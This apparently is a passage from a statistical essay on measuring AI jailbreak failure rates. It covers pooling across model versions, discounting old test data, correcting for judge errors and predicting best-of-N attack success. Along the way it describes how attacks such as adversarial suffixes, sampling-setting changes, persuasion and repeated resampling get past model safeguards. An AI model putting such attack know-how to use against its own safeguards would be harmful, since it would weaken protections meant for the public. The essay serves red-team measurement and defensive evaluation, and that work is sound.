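They report that success rates fell in three of the four families, but they compare the first column with the last, which includes Spanish. In English alone, GPT's improvement shrinks from 4.5 percentage points to about 1, and Pixtral's from 21 to 12. Successors can also differ in more than age. The earlier Pixtral had 12 billion parameters, and the later one was Pixtral Large. A joint model of both data sets could use the shared prompts, but its version effect would still include such differences.

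### Versions come in order

The model so far treats version effects as exchangeable draws from one population. That is hard to defend, because developers usually build each version on the last. We would therefore expect version 5's failure rate to be closer to version 4's than to version 1's.

A random walk expresses this expectation:

version effect = previous version's effect + step, with step ~ Normal(0, τ²)

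The standard deviation τ describes how far the log-odds typically move between releases. Suppose four versions had failure rates of 16%, 8%, 4% and 2%, all measured precisely. Before the fifth version is tested, an exchangeable model centres its prediction on the average log-odds, which corresponds to 5.8%. A random walk predicts 2%. A random walk with a trend, which assumes the improvement will continue, predicts about 1%.

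Assuming a trend across versions is risky. In Franco's results for tree search and persuasion combined, the success rate fell from 5.8% for Opus 4.8 to 2.7% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.2% for Fable 5.1. Based on the first two rates, a trend would have predicted 1.3% for Fable 5.1, a plain random walk 2.7% and an exchangeable model 4.0%. All three predictions are too low, and the trend's is the furthest off. The two steps were −0.8 and +1.2 in log-odds, which suggests a τ of around 1, but two steps are very little evidence, and the first crosses from one line of models to another.

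Interactions can follow random walks too, so an unusual weakness carries over from one version to the next until something changes it. A team could also assume a larger τ for a full retraining than for a small patch.

### Discounting the old counts

The power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000, is a simpler way to use old data cautiously. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power w between 0 and 1:

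prior ∝ (likelihood of old data)^w × base prior

*The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) explains that a weight of 0 discards the old data and a weight of 1 counts them equally with new data. With a weight of w, k₀ failures in n₀ old attempts count as wk₀ failures in wn₀ attempts.

In a hypothetical example, attacks in one category succeeded 60 times in 600 attempts on the old version and 0 times in 40 attempts on the new one. The base prior is Beta(1, 49), which has a mean of 2% and carries as much weight as 50 attempts.

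| Weight on old data | Old data count as | Posterior | Estimate | 95% of probability lies below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Beta(1, 89) | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| 0.1 | 6/60 | Beta(7, 143) | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| 1 | 60/600 | Beta(61, 629) | 8.8% | 10.7% |

If the failure rate were still 10%, the chance of 40 attempts without a failure would be 0.9^40, or about 1.5%, so the old and new data conflict. Giving the old data full weight nearly ignores this conflict. But the 1.1% estimate relies heavily on the base prior, since 40 clean attempts alone are consistent with rates up to 7.2%. The middle estimate, 4.7%, is a compromise between two different possibilities, that the fix worked and that it did not. The true rate may not be close to 4.7% or to the average of the other two estimates.

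The choice of weight is really a judgement about how much versions change. *ANPP* (2024), which adapts the power prior to several old data sets, notes that Chen and Ibrahim derived a formula in 2006 linking the weight to the variance in a hierarchical model. For a random walk on the log-odds, a normal approximation gives:

w = 1/(1 + n₀τ²p(1 − p))

where p is the old failure rate. In the invented case, a weight of 0.1 corresponds to a τ of 0.41, so a typical step multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5. If τ is 1, the weight is 0.018 and the 600 old attempts count as 11. The estimate is then 2.1%. More testing of the old version would hardly help, because the uncertainty about the step between versions would remain.

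A team can also weight old results differently for each category. *Hi3+3* (2020), a design for trials that look for a safe dose of a drug, lets the weight on old data vary by dose. A red team could similarly give little weight to old results for techniques that the developer has patched and more weight to results for techniques it has not.

That would not have helped with Fable 5.1, where persuasion became much more effective. A red team making 100 persuasion attempts would expect about eight failures. With the same base prior and no old data, eight failures give an estimate of 6.0%. Adding the Fable 5 results at a weight of 0.1 lowers it to 1.3%, and full weight lowers it to 0.5%. Old data can therefore make the estimate too low after a new weakness appears, as well as too high after a fix.

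### Letting the data set the weight

Instead of choosing a weight, an analyst can give it a prior distribution and update it along with the failure rate. Statisticians call this the normalized power prior. If every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the invented counts lower the average weight only from 0.5 to about 0.28, and the estimated failure rate is about 5.3%.

Another approach is the robust meta-analytic prior, which *From priors to performance* (2026) describes as a mixture of a prior derived from the old data and a vague one. The mixture prior for odd categories works the same way. Suppose the two components have equal prior weights and are Beta(61, 589), which is the base prior updated with all the old counts, and Beta(1, 49). Forty attempts without a failure have a probability of 2.2% under the first and 55% under the second, so the posterior weight on the old data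 falls to 4% and the estimated failure rate to 1.4%.

Both methods adjust how much they borrow based on the data, but one estimate is almost four times the other. With only 40 new attempts, the assumptions about the weight affect the estimates more than the evidence does.

More data would only partly solve this problem. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) proves that as samples grow, the learned weight on the old data goes to zero if the old and new data differ at all, but does not converge to one if they are fully compatible. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows the latter result for normal data and, approximately, for binomial data. One way to understand this is that a match between two versions is a single observation of how similar versions are, however many attempts were made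 on each.

Shen and colleagues suggest designing the prior on the weight given to earlier data so that it favours borrowing when the earlier and current data agree and limits it when they conflict. How much to borrow remained an open question for over two decades, according to *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026).

### Patches and replayed tests

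All these methods interpret a conflict between old and new counts as a change in the failure rate. The test may have changed instead.

Developers train new versions on the failures that red teams report. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* says developers may increasingly set systems to refuse prompts with known jailbreak characteristics, and that these refusals might be tested separately from refusals of the harmful request itself. A new version can then pass a replayed test but still fail on small variations of the same attack.

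If the 40 prompts are new, 40 attempts without a failure are 45 times as probable at a failure rate of 1% as at 10%. If the developer has trained the model to refuse those exact prompts, a clean run is almost certain at either rate, so it provides hardly any evidence about new variants. An analyst who uses the binomial likelihood for a replayed test would wrongly count a clean run as strong evidence of a fix.

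Replaying only the attacks that worked can also make a model look safer when nothing has changed. Suppose all 600 old prompts had the same 10% chance of success, and 60 succeeded by luck. Replaying those 60 on the same version would produce about six successes, which would look like a 90% drop. Some prompts work far more reliably than others, so the real drop would be smaller, but a team should still replay the failed attempts as well.

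Published attacks have a similar weakness as a measure of progress. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell for newer models, most clearly within a model family. Better safety training would produce this pattern, but so would narrow training against well-known methods.

Testers respond to these changes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two tests, six months apart, of safeguards against requests for help with biological misuse. In the earlier test, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that worked across many such requests. The later test, on a different system, took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak. Replaying public attacks on the second system would presumably have found nothing. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's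 work, Davies says that attackers have devised more sophisticated methods every time defenders have made progress.

These times cannot replace failure counts. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents the roughly 40-fold increase as a change "between model generations", but the institute does not name the two systems or indicate that one replaced the other. There is also only one success for each system, so if the chance of success per hour were constant, the 95% interval for the true ratio would run from about 1 to about 1,600.

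Progress also varies greatly by category. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, because companies concentrate their protections on a narrow set of topics. A model can therefore look robust in its system card, the developer's published safety report, and still fail publicly within days. In the category-by-version model, this variation is an interaction that depends on where the developer focused its effort. General capability predicts it poorly. In a public attack competition the institute helped run, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A record of which categories the developer patched would be a useful covariate, along with failures and attempts for each category on successive versions of one model.

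### Lessons from software reliability

Software reliability growth models predict how a program's failure rate changes as engineers fix its faults. In one of the earliest, which Jelinski and Moranda published in 1972, a program starts with N faults that contribute equally to the failure rate, and each fix removes one. A program with ten faults and a 10% failure rate would have a 6% rate after four fixes. The analyst estimates N from how quickly failures become less frequent.

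A statistical model that allows only improvement between versions suits a jailbreak filter with separate rules better than it suits a retrained AI model. It assumes that a fix removes one fault and creates no others, but retraining changes the whole system. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, tree search became less successful on child-safety requests, but persuasion became far more successful overall. The statistical model could not represent that second change.

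*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns that the more data engineers have on an old system, the more slowly their estimate for its replacement approaches the new failure rate. It recommends modelling the expected change instead, which it says only expert judgement can supply. Before testing begins, a red team can ask the developer what changed and what effect to expect, then use the answer to set the centre and size of the step between versions.

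Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the beliefs that the evidence supports. It then finds the least favourable posterior across all prior distributions consistent with those beliefs. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes work that applies this approach when evidence suggests that a new system improves on the one it replaces. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a similar use for a system that moves to a new environment.

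Suppose an assessor gives a patch a 50% chance of having cut the failure rate to 1% or less, and doesn't specify how the other 50% is distributed. For the claim that the rate is at most 5%, the least favourable prior puts half the probability at exactly 1% and half just above 5%. The probability of no failures in 40 attempts on new prompts is 67% at the lower rate and 13% at the higher one. After 40 clean attempts, the chance that the rate is at most 5% is therefore at least 0.67/(0.67 + 0.13), or 84%. Raising that lower bound to 95% would take 72 clean attempts.

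This two-point prior only sets a limit on how bad the answer can be, given the assessor's one belief, so nobody has to believe the prior itself. If the assessor's belief is overconfident, the limit will be too optimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) calls this conservatism "relative, not absolute". The calculation also fails if the developer has trained on the prompts.

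### Tests that make versions comparable

In the most useful design, testers run the same new prompts on both versions. They write the prompts after the developer has finished the new version, so the prompts cannot be in its training data. Using the same prompts matters because prompts vary so much in how often they cause failures. With the standard deviation of 1.74 that Ford and colleagues found for prompt effects, two separate sets of 40 prompts would typically differ in average odds of failure by a factor of about 1.5, even on the same model.

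Adding the old prompts then shows how far a fix generalises. The rates below are invented:

| Prompts | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| From the earlier test | 10% | 0% |
| Newly written | 9% | 6% |

The problem appears completely fixed on the old prompts, but failures fell by only a third on the new ones. Confirming the smaller change takes much more testing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 9% to 6%, a team would need about 1,200 independent attempts on each version, compared with about 100 for a fall from 10% to 1%. Matched prompts would reduce the 1,200.

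The same testers should attack both versions, in random order and without knowing which is which. Prompts developed against one version will suit that version, so the team should have testers develop attacks on each and then try every attack on both. The team should treat automated attackers the same way, because their success depends on the gap in ability between attacker and target that Panfilov and colleagues measured.

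The number of tries and the judging rule must also stay fixed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. In another of its tests, repeating unchanged requests had a measured success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% when a language model graded the answers. Franco's ranking also depends on the judging rule. Opus 4.8 is slightly less robust than Fable 5.1 if two of the five judges are enough to count a success, but clearly more robust if four must agree.

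*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, applies one protocol to four models from several developers and compares how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. An attacker could break the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Applying the protocol to successive versions of one model would give results that can be compared across versions, though in dollars instead of failure rates.

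Franco notes that attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would show how much of the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 came from the model, but nobody has done this. Outside testers can't run this comparison once the developer withdraws the old version, so a red team should plan it before then.

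## What the pooled rate measures

A hierarchical model can pool any table of failures and attempts, including one whose rows measure different things. Suppose a red team makes one attempt at each role-play request, but makes ten attempts at each multi-turn request and records a failure if any of them works. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working, the role-play row will show a rate of about 2% and the multi-turn row about 18%. The counts don't show that the rows were scored differently, so the fitted model would treat the gap as a real difference between categories and pool the other rows less.

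An estimand is the exact quantity that an estimate should approximate. Pooling two rates makes sense only if their estimands are of the same kind.

### Four choices behind a success rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published attack success rates (ASRs) often fail this test. They argue that four choices together determine what an ASR estimates: the attack goals (the harmful requests and how common each kind is), the success criteria (which responses count), the conditions (the attacker's access and resources), and the aggregation rule (how several attempts at one goal become a single verdict). Comparing rates that differ in any of these is like comparing three-year survival under one drug with two-year survival under another.

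Their main example concerns how results are aggregated. An earlier study compared two attacks on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. One, called GCG, searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request. The other, generation exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The study reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for generation exploitation. But it generated one response per request for GCG, while for generation exploitation it generated eight responses under each of 49 settings and kept the most promising of the 392. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts.

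Chouldechova and colleagues then drew 49 responses per request under each setting. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20% under nearly all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success rose with the temperature. At higher temperatures, some requests that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance of success, while others became less likely to succeed.

They also tested the effect of repetition alone by sending 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature. Of these requests, 83% succeeded at least once. A large comparison of jailbreaks, with about 50 attempts per request, had reported 88% for its best method on that model and below 60% for most of the others. The judges differed, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but much of the apparent effectiveness of those jailbreaks may have come from the number of attempts.

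The choice of goals can also distort a rate. The same 160 requests include "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?", which almost no provider would want its model to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues judge that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly violates the policy it is meant to test. If a red team pooled a category like this with the others, harmless answers counted as failures would raise the estimated failure rate for every category.

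The denominator matters only when a team is estimating a failure rate. A team that just wants an example of a failure can ignore it, since one jailbreak proves that a weakness exists.

### A fixed list of categories or an open one

Even when all the rows match, "the overall failure rate" can mean two things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions that could have been in it. The report compares ways of estimating both, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks.

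A red team has a corresponding choice between estimating the average rate over its six categories and estimating the mean of the population they represent. Suppose category rates in the population follow a Beta(2, 98) distribution and the team takes the plain average of the six observed proportions. With the attempts in the invented table, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points for the six-category average and 1.0 for the population mean. With 2,000 attempts in every category, the error for the six-category average falls to 0.13 points, but the error for the population mean falls only to 0.58, because six is still a small sample of categories. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, points out that two models can therefore differ significantly on a fixed benchmark but not on the wider population. Similarly, two model versions could differ significantly on a fixed list of jailbreaks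 but not on the population of jailbreaks it represents.

In a hierarchical model, the category estimates describe the fixed list and the hyperparameters describe the open one. The open list requires a stronger assumption, that new categories will resemble the known ones. A taxonomy contains techniques that people have already found, and attackers have a reason to invent new ones when those stop working, so a future category may well have a higher failure rate than the known categories suggest. A developer checking whether known attacks still work can use the fixed list and avoid that assumption.

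### When most recorded failures are mistakes

The success criteria describe what should count as a failure, but a judge decides what does count. A judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate is θ, the expected ASR is:

expected ASR = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

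The table applies this to a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%.

| True failure rate | Expected ASR | Share of flagged responses that are real failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 18% |
| 2% | 3.8% | 48% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 83% |

When the true rate is 0.5%, the measured ASR is almost five times the true rate, and four in five flags are false positives. More attempts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

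False positives also distort pooling because they occur at about the same rate in every category, which makes the categories look more alike than they are. In the table, a hundredfold difference in true rates becomes a fivefold difference in ASR. If the true rates have a mean of 0.5% and a prior strength of 100, the flagged rates have a mean of 2.4% and a prior strength of about 620. The analyst would then shrink every category strongly toward a common rate that consists mostly of judge error.

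The invented table has ten failures in 500 attempts. A judge with an FPR of 2% would report that many on average even if the model never failed.

Epidemiologists met the same difficulty in 2020, when a Stanford team tested a sample of people in Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus infection. According to *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), a post on Gelman's blog, 1.5% tested positive and critics worried about false positives. A test that wrongly flagged 1.5% of uninfected people would have given the same result if nobody had been infected. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) warns that when a condition is rare, estimates of its prevalence can depend heavily on small uncertainties about the test.

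### How wrong judges are

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report behind FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured an automated judge's error rates by comparing its labels for 600 responses with those of members of their red team. The judge wrongly flagged 8 of 354 harmless responses (2.3%) and missed 58 of 246 real jailbreaks (23.6%). Its false-positive rate was 7.6% for chemical weapons and zero in 92 responses for cyberattacks. It missed a third of the biological jailbreaks but only 11% of the cyber ones.

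An FPR of 7.6% would produce 4.6 false flags in the multi-turn row's 60 attempts, which is more than the four flags the row has. This category may therefore have stood out in every earlier analysis only because multi-turn transcripts are hard for the judge to grade.

Human labellers also make mistakes when failures are rare. On the first pass, Timm and colleagues' labellers marked 5 of 100 responses from GPT-5.5 as jailbreaks. The judge flagged none of these five but flagged two others. Reviewers who didn't know either verdict then rejected all seven, so the measured rate was 5% from the labellers, 2% from the judge and 0% after review. The reviewers re-examined only the cases where labeller and judge disagreed, so any mistakes the two shared are still in the data, and the judge's published error rates are probably slightly too low.

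Other judges do much worse. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested several judges on 596 human-labelled responses. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the real failures, and 83.5% of its flags were correct, so it counted about 17% too many failures. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65% of the real failures. With the weakest, the measured ASR would have been about 7% of the true one.

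*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most discouraging figures. It collected human labels for 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful, and people agreed that only 1,437 of them, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its counts are clear.) On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance. That subset is harder to judge than an ordinary log, because the first judge had already misclassified every harmless response in it. But the errors also varied with the attack, the target model and the type of harm, which are what a red team wants to compare.

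High overall accuracy doesn't prevent this. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail half the time and the judge correctly labels 80% of each model's responses. On the first model, the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, so the measured ASR is 46%. On the second, it has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, so the measured ASR is 60%.

### Correcting for the judge

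If the two error rates are known, solving the formula for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

An ASR of 2.44% becomes (0.0244 − 0.02)/0.88, or 0.5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language-model judges and work out its uncertainty. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

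[ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here n is the number of attempts, m₀ the number of human-labelled harmless responses and m₁ the number of human-labelled failures. When θ is small, the last term in the brackets is close to zero, so the precision depends on m₀. With a true rate of 0.5% and 354 labelled harmless responses, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points even with unlimited attempts. Reducing it to 0.25 points, half the true rate, would take about 4,000 labels.

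A small team can read every flagged response, which takes less work than estimating the FPR. In 500 attempts at a true failure rate of 0.5%, the judge would flag about 12 responses, and reading them all removes the false positives. It doesn't find the failures the judge missed. If people also read 200 randomly chosen unflagged responses and find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on the failure rate among unflagged responses, which is three times the true rate of 0.5%.

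Estimating the TPR directly requires real failures, and a robust model produces very few. Timm and colleagues found none among 100 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 or 100 from GPT-5.5, so their miss rates come entirely from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. To use those rates for another model, an analyst must assume that the judge misses the same share of that model's failures, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance. The paper also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the TPR and FPR are close. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that judge error rates do not in general carry over between AI agents. It recommends correcting only where the labelled data cover the target and reporting a range of possible values elsewhere.

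Some methods avoid the assumption by using human labels of outputs from the model under test. One estimator in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) first predicts the human verdict from the judge's verdict and averages the predictions over the large judge-labelled set. It then adds the average prediction error from the small human-labelled set. These methods need new human labels for every model.

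### Putting the judge into the hierarchical model

The Rogan–Gladen formula can give impossible answers. For the prompt injection row, with no flags in 25 attempts, it gives (0 − 0.02)/0.88, or −2.3%. A Bayesian model rules out negative rates. In the simulations of *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Bayesian estimates were also less biased than the formula's.

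In the hierarchical model, only the line for the counts changes:

flagged responses ~ Binomial(n, TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ))

The TPR and FPR have their own priors, which the human labels update. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) builds such a model, with flat Beta(1, 1) priors for each judge's sensitivity (the TPR) and specificity (one minus the FPR). With the same priors, Timm and colleagues' labels would give posteriors of Beta(9, 347) for the FPR and Beta(189, 59) for the TPR. The posterior for θ is no longer a Beta distribution, so software has to approximate it.

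Correcting for the judge's errors changes the conclusion from the invented table. Suppose the judge has a false positive rate of exactly 2% and a true positive rate of 90%, and all six categories share one failure rate with a uniform prior. The most probable failure rate is then zero, and 95% of the posterior probability lies below about 1.8%. With a perfect judge, the same ten flags gave an estimate of 2.0% and an interval from 1.1% to 3.6%.

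If the judge's errors differ between categories, the model can give each category its own FPR, drawn from a shared population distribution, as Gelman and Carpenter's hierarchical model does for the error rates of medical tests. But the flag counts depend only on the combined probability, TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ), so a category with many flags could have a high failure rate or a high FPR. Pooling cannot distinguish the two, so the team needs some human labels from every category, and preferably from every model version.

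A simpler model adds a term for the grader to the log-odds. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes Bayesian models that use such terms to jointly estimate an AI model's performance and the quality of its judges. A single grader term fits badly for rare failures because it multiplies the odds of a flag by the same factor at every true failure rate. A judge with an FPR of 2% multiplies the odds by about 21 when the true rate is 0.1% but by only 1.3 when it is 5%.

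One can also estimate judge error without human labels by having a judge rate each response several times. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) does this with a model that treats the true verdict as unknown and allows for correlation between repeated ratings. The model has to assume that the judge is more likely to accept a truly positive item than a truly negative one. Repetition cannot expose a mistake that the judge makes every time, and adding judges may not help either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours on which its judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

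### From one attempt to many

A rate per attempt suits a developer who expects users to try a harmful request only once. But a determined attacker can repeat the request hundreds of times. The relevant measure is then ASR@N, the share of goals an attacker achieves at least once in N attempts.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict this risk with a method called SABER. Each attack goal has its own chance θ of success per attempt, and these chances follow a Beta(a, b) distribution across goals. This is the same Beta-binomial model, with goals in place of categories.

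If a goal's chance is θ, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. Multiplying the Beta density by this factor has the effect of adding N to b, so the average over all goals is a ratio of two Beta functions:

1 − ASR@N = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b)

For large N this simplifies to:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − C × N^(−a)

The constant C is Γ(a + b)/Γ(b), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. After N attempts, the goals not yet achieved are mostly those with a chance of success below about 1/N per attempt. Near zero the Beta density is proportional to θ^(a − 1), so the share of goals below 1/N is proportional to N^(−a). This is why the exponent depends only on a. When a is small, many goals are very hard to achieve, so the ASR rises slowly.

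In the table, the average chance per attempt is 9.1% in every row.

| Distribution of chances across goals | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 9.1% | 61% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Beta(4, 40) | 9.1% | 58% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Beta(0.4, 4) | 9.1% | 41% | 74% | 89% |
| Beta(0.1, 1) | 9.1% | 25% | 40% | 52% |

With Beta(0.4, 4), once the number of attempts is large, each further tenfold increase leaves about 40% of the unachieved goals still unachieved. The attacker soon achieves the easy goals and spends the remaining attempts on hard ones.

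Feng and colleagues fit a and b by marginal likelihood. Their preferred version then starts from the ASR observed after n attempts and uses only a to extend it:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^a

The method was tested on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with three attacks, two target models and two judges. It used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate after 1,000. Over the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the average error was 1.66 percentage points and the largest was 6. The paper's introduction gives the average as 1.25, but the abstract and the results table both give 1.66, which matches the average of the table's rows.

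The comparison method had an average error of 12.04 points. It estimates each request separately, so a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets a chance of zero and counts as safe forever. Its predictions were therefore nearly always too low. SABER instead uses the other requests to estimate how many of these zeros are actually small positive chances. Here, pooling clearly improves predictions from real jailbreak counts, though the units are goals and most of the attacks eventually succeeded.

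The method needs fewer attempts per request when it predicts ASR over a smaller number of attempts. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, it predicted an ASR@50 of 93.05% from ten attempts per request. The actual figure was 93.3%, and estimating each request separately gave 70.6%. Using only 40 of the 159 requests made the method somewhat less accurate, raising the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

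Feng and colleagues also show that the number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters and capitals succeeds less often on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, but more often within fifteen attempts. A red team that ranked the two techniques by failure rate per attempt would put them in the wrong order for an attacker who keeps trying.

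### Why a category's average is not enough

The pooled estimate for prompt injection was 1.6% per attempt, which is compatible with very different success rates over repeated attempts. If every goal had exactly that chance, 80% would succeed within 100 attempts. If the chances varied across goals as Beta(0.1, 6.15), which has the same mean, only about 25% would.

Shrinkage cannot supply the missing information, because it uses a population that describes how average rates differ between categories, while the results of repeated attempts depend on how chances differ between goals within a category. The team cannot estimate that variation from its 25 attempts if each had a different goal, because the probability of any set of results would then depend only on the average chance, however widely the goals vary. The team needs several attempts at some goals and a log that shows which goal each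 attempt had.

NIST gives a similar example from ordinary benchmarks. A set of language models averaged about 83% on both a group of questions about tables and a group about logical fallacies. The models answered any one table question more consistently, but their scores varied more from question to question. Repeated attempts would therefore help less on the table questions.

The chance of a false success also grows with the number of attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless responses 64% of the time. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, 63% of completely safe goals will have at least one false success after 1,000 attempts. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied most on repeated sampling had the highest ASR before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

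These mistakes distort SABER's estimate of a the most, because it depends on the goals with the smallest chances. Feng and colleagues check their predictions against the same judge's verdicts, so their tests cannot detect the problem. Their own results suggest that it matters, since ASR@1000 for the letter-changing attack on Llama-3.1-8B was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other.

The Beta distribution also assumes that every goal has some chance of success, so the predicted ASR always approaches 100% as attempts increase. If a filter makes a tenth of the goals impossible, the true ASR will never pass 90%, and 100 attempts per goal may be too few to tell impossible goals from difficult ones. The formula treats attempts as independent repetitions, which suits automated resampling better than human testers who learn from each refusal.

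A fuller hierarchical model would nest goals within categories and categories within a population. To reduce the data needed, the categories could have different means but share one parameter for how widely goals vary. Even so, testing 40 goals in each of six categories, with ten attempts per goal, would take 2,400 attempts, nearly five times as many as in the invented exercise. At an average failure rate of 2%, about four-fifths of those goals would show no failures if all were equally vulnerable, and more would if their vulnerability varied. The team could therefore estimate the spread between goals only roughly, and its forecast for 1,000 attempts would depend heavily on the prior for that spread.
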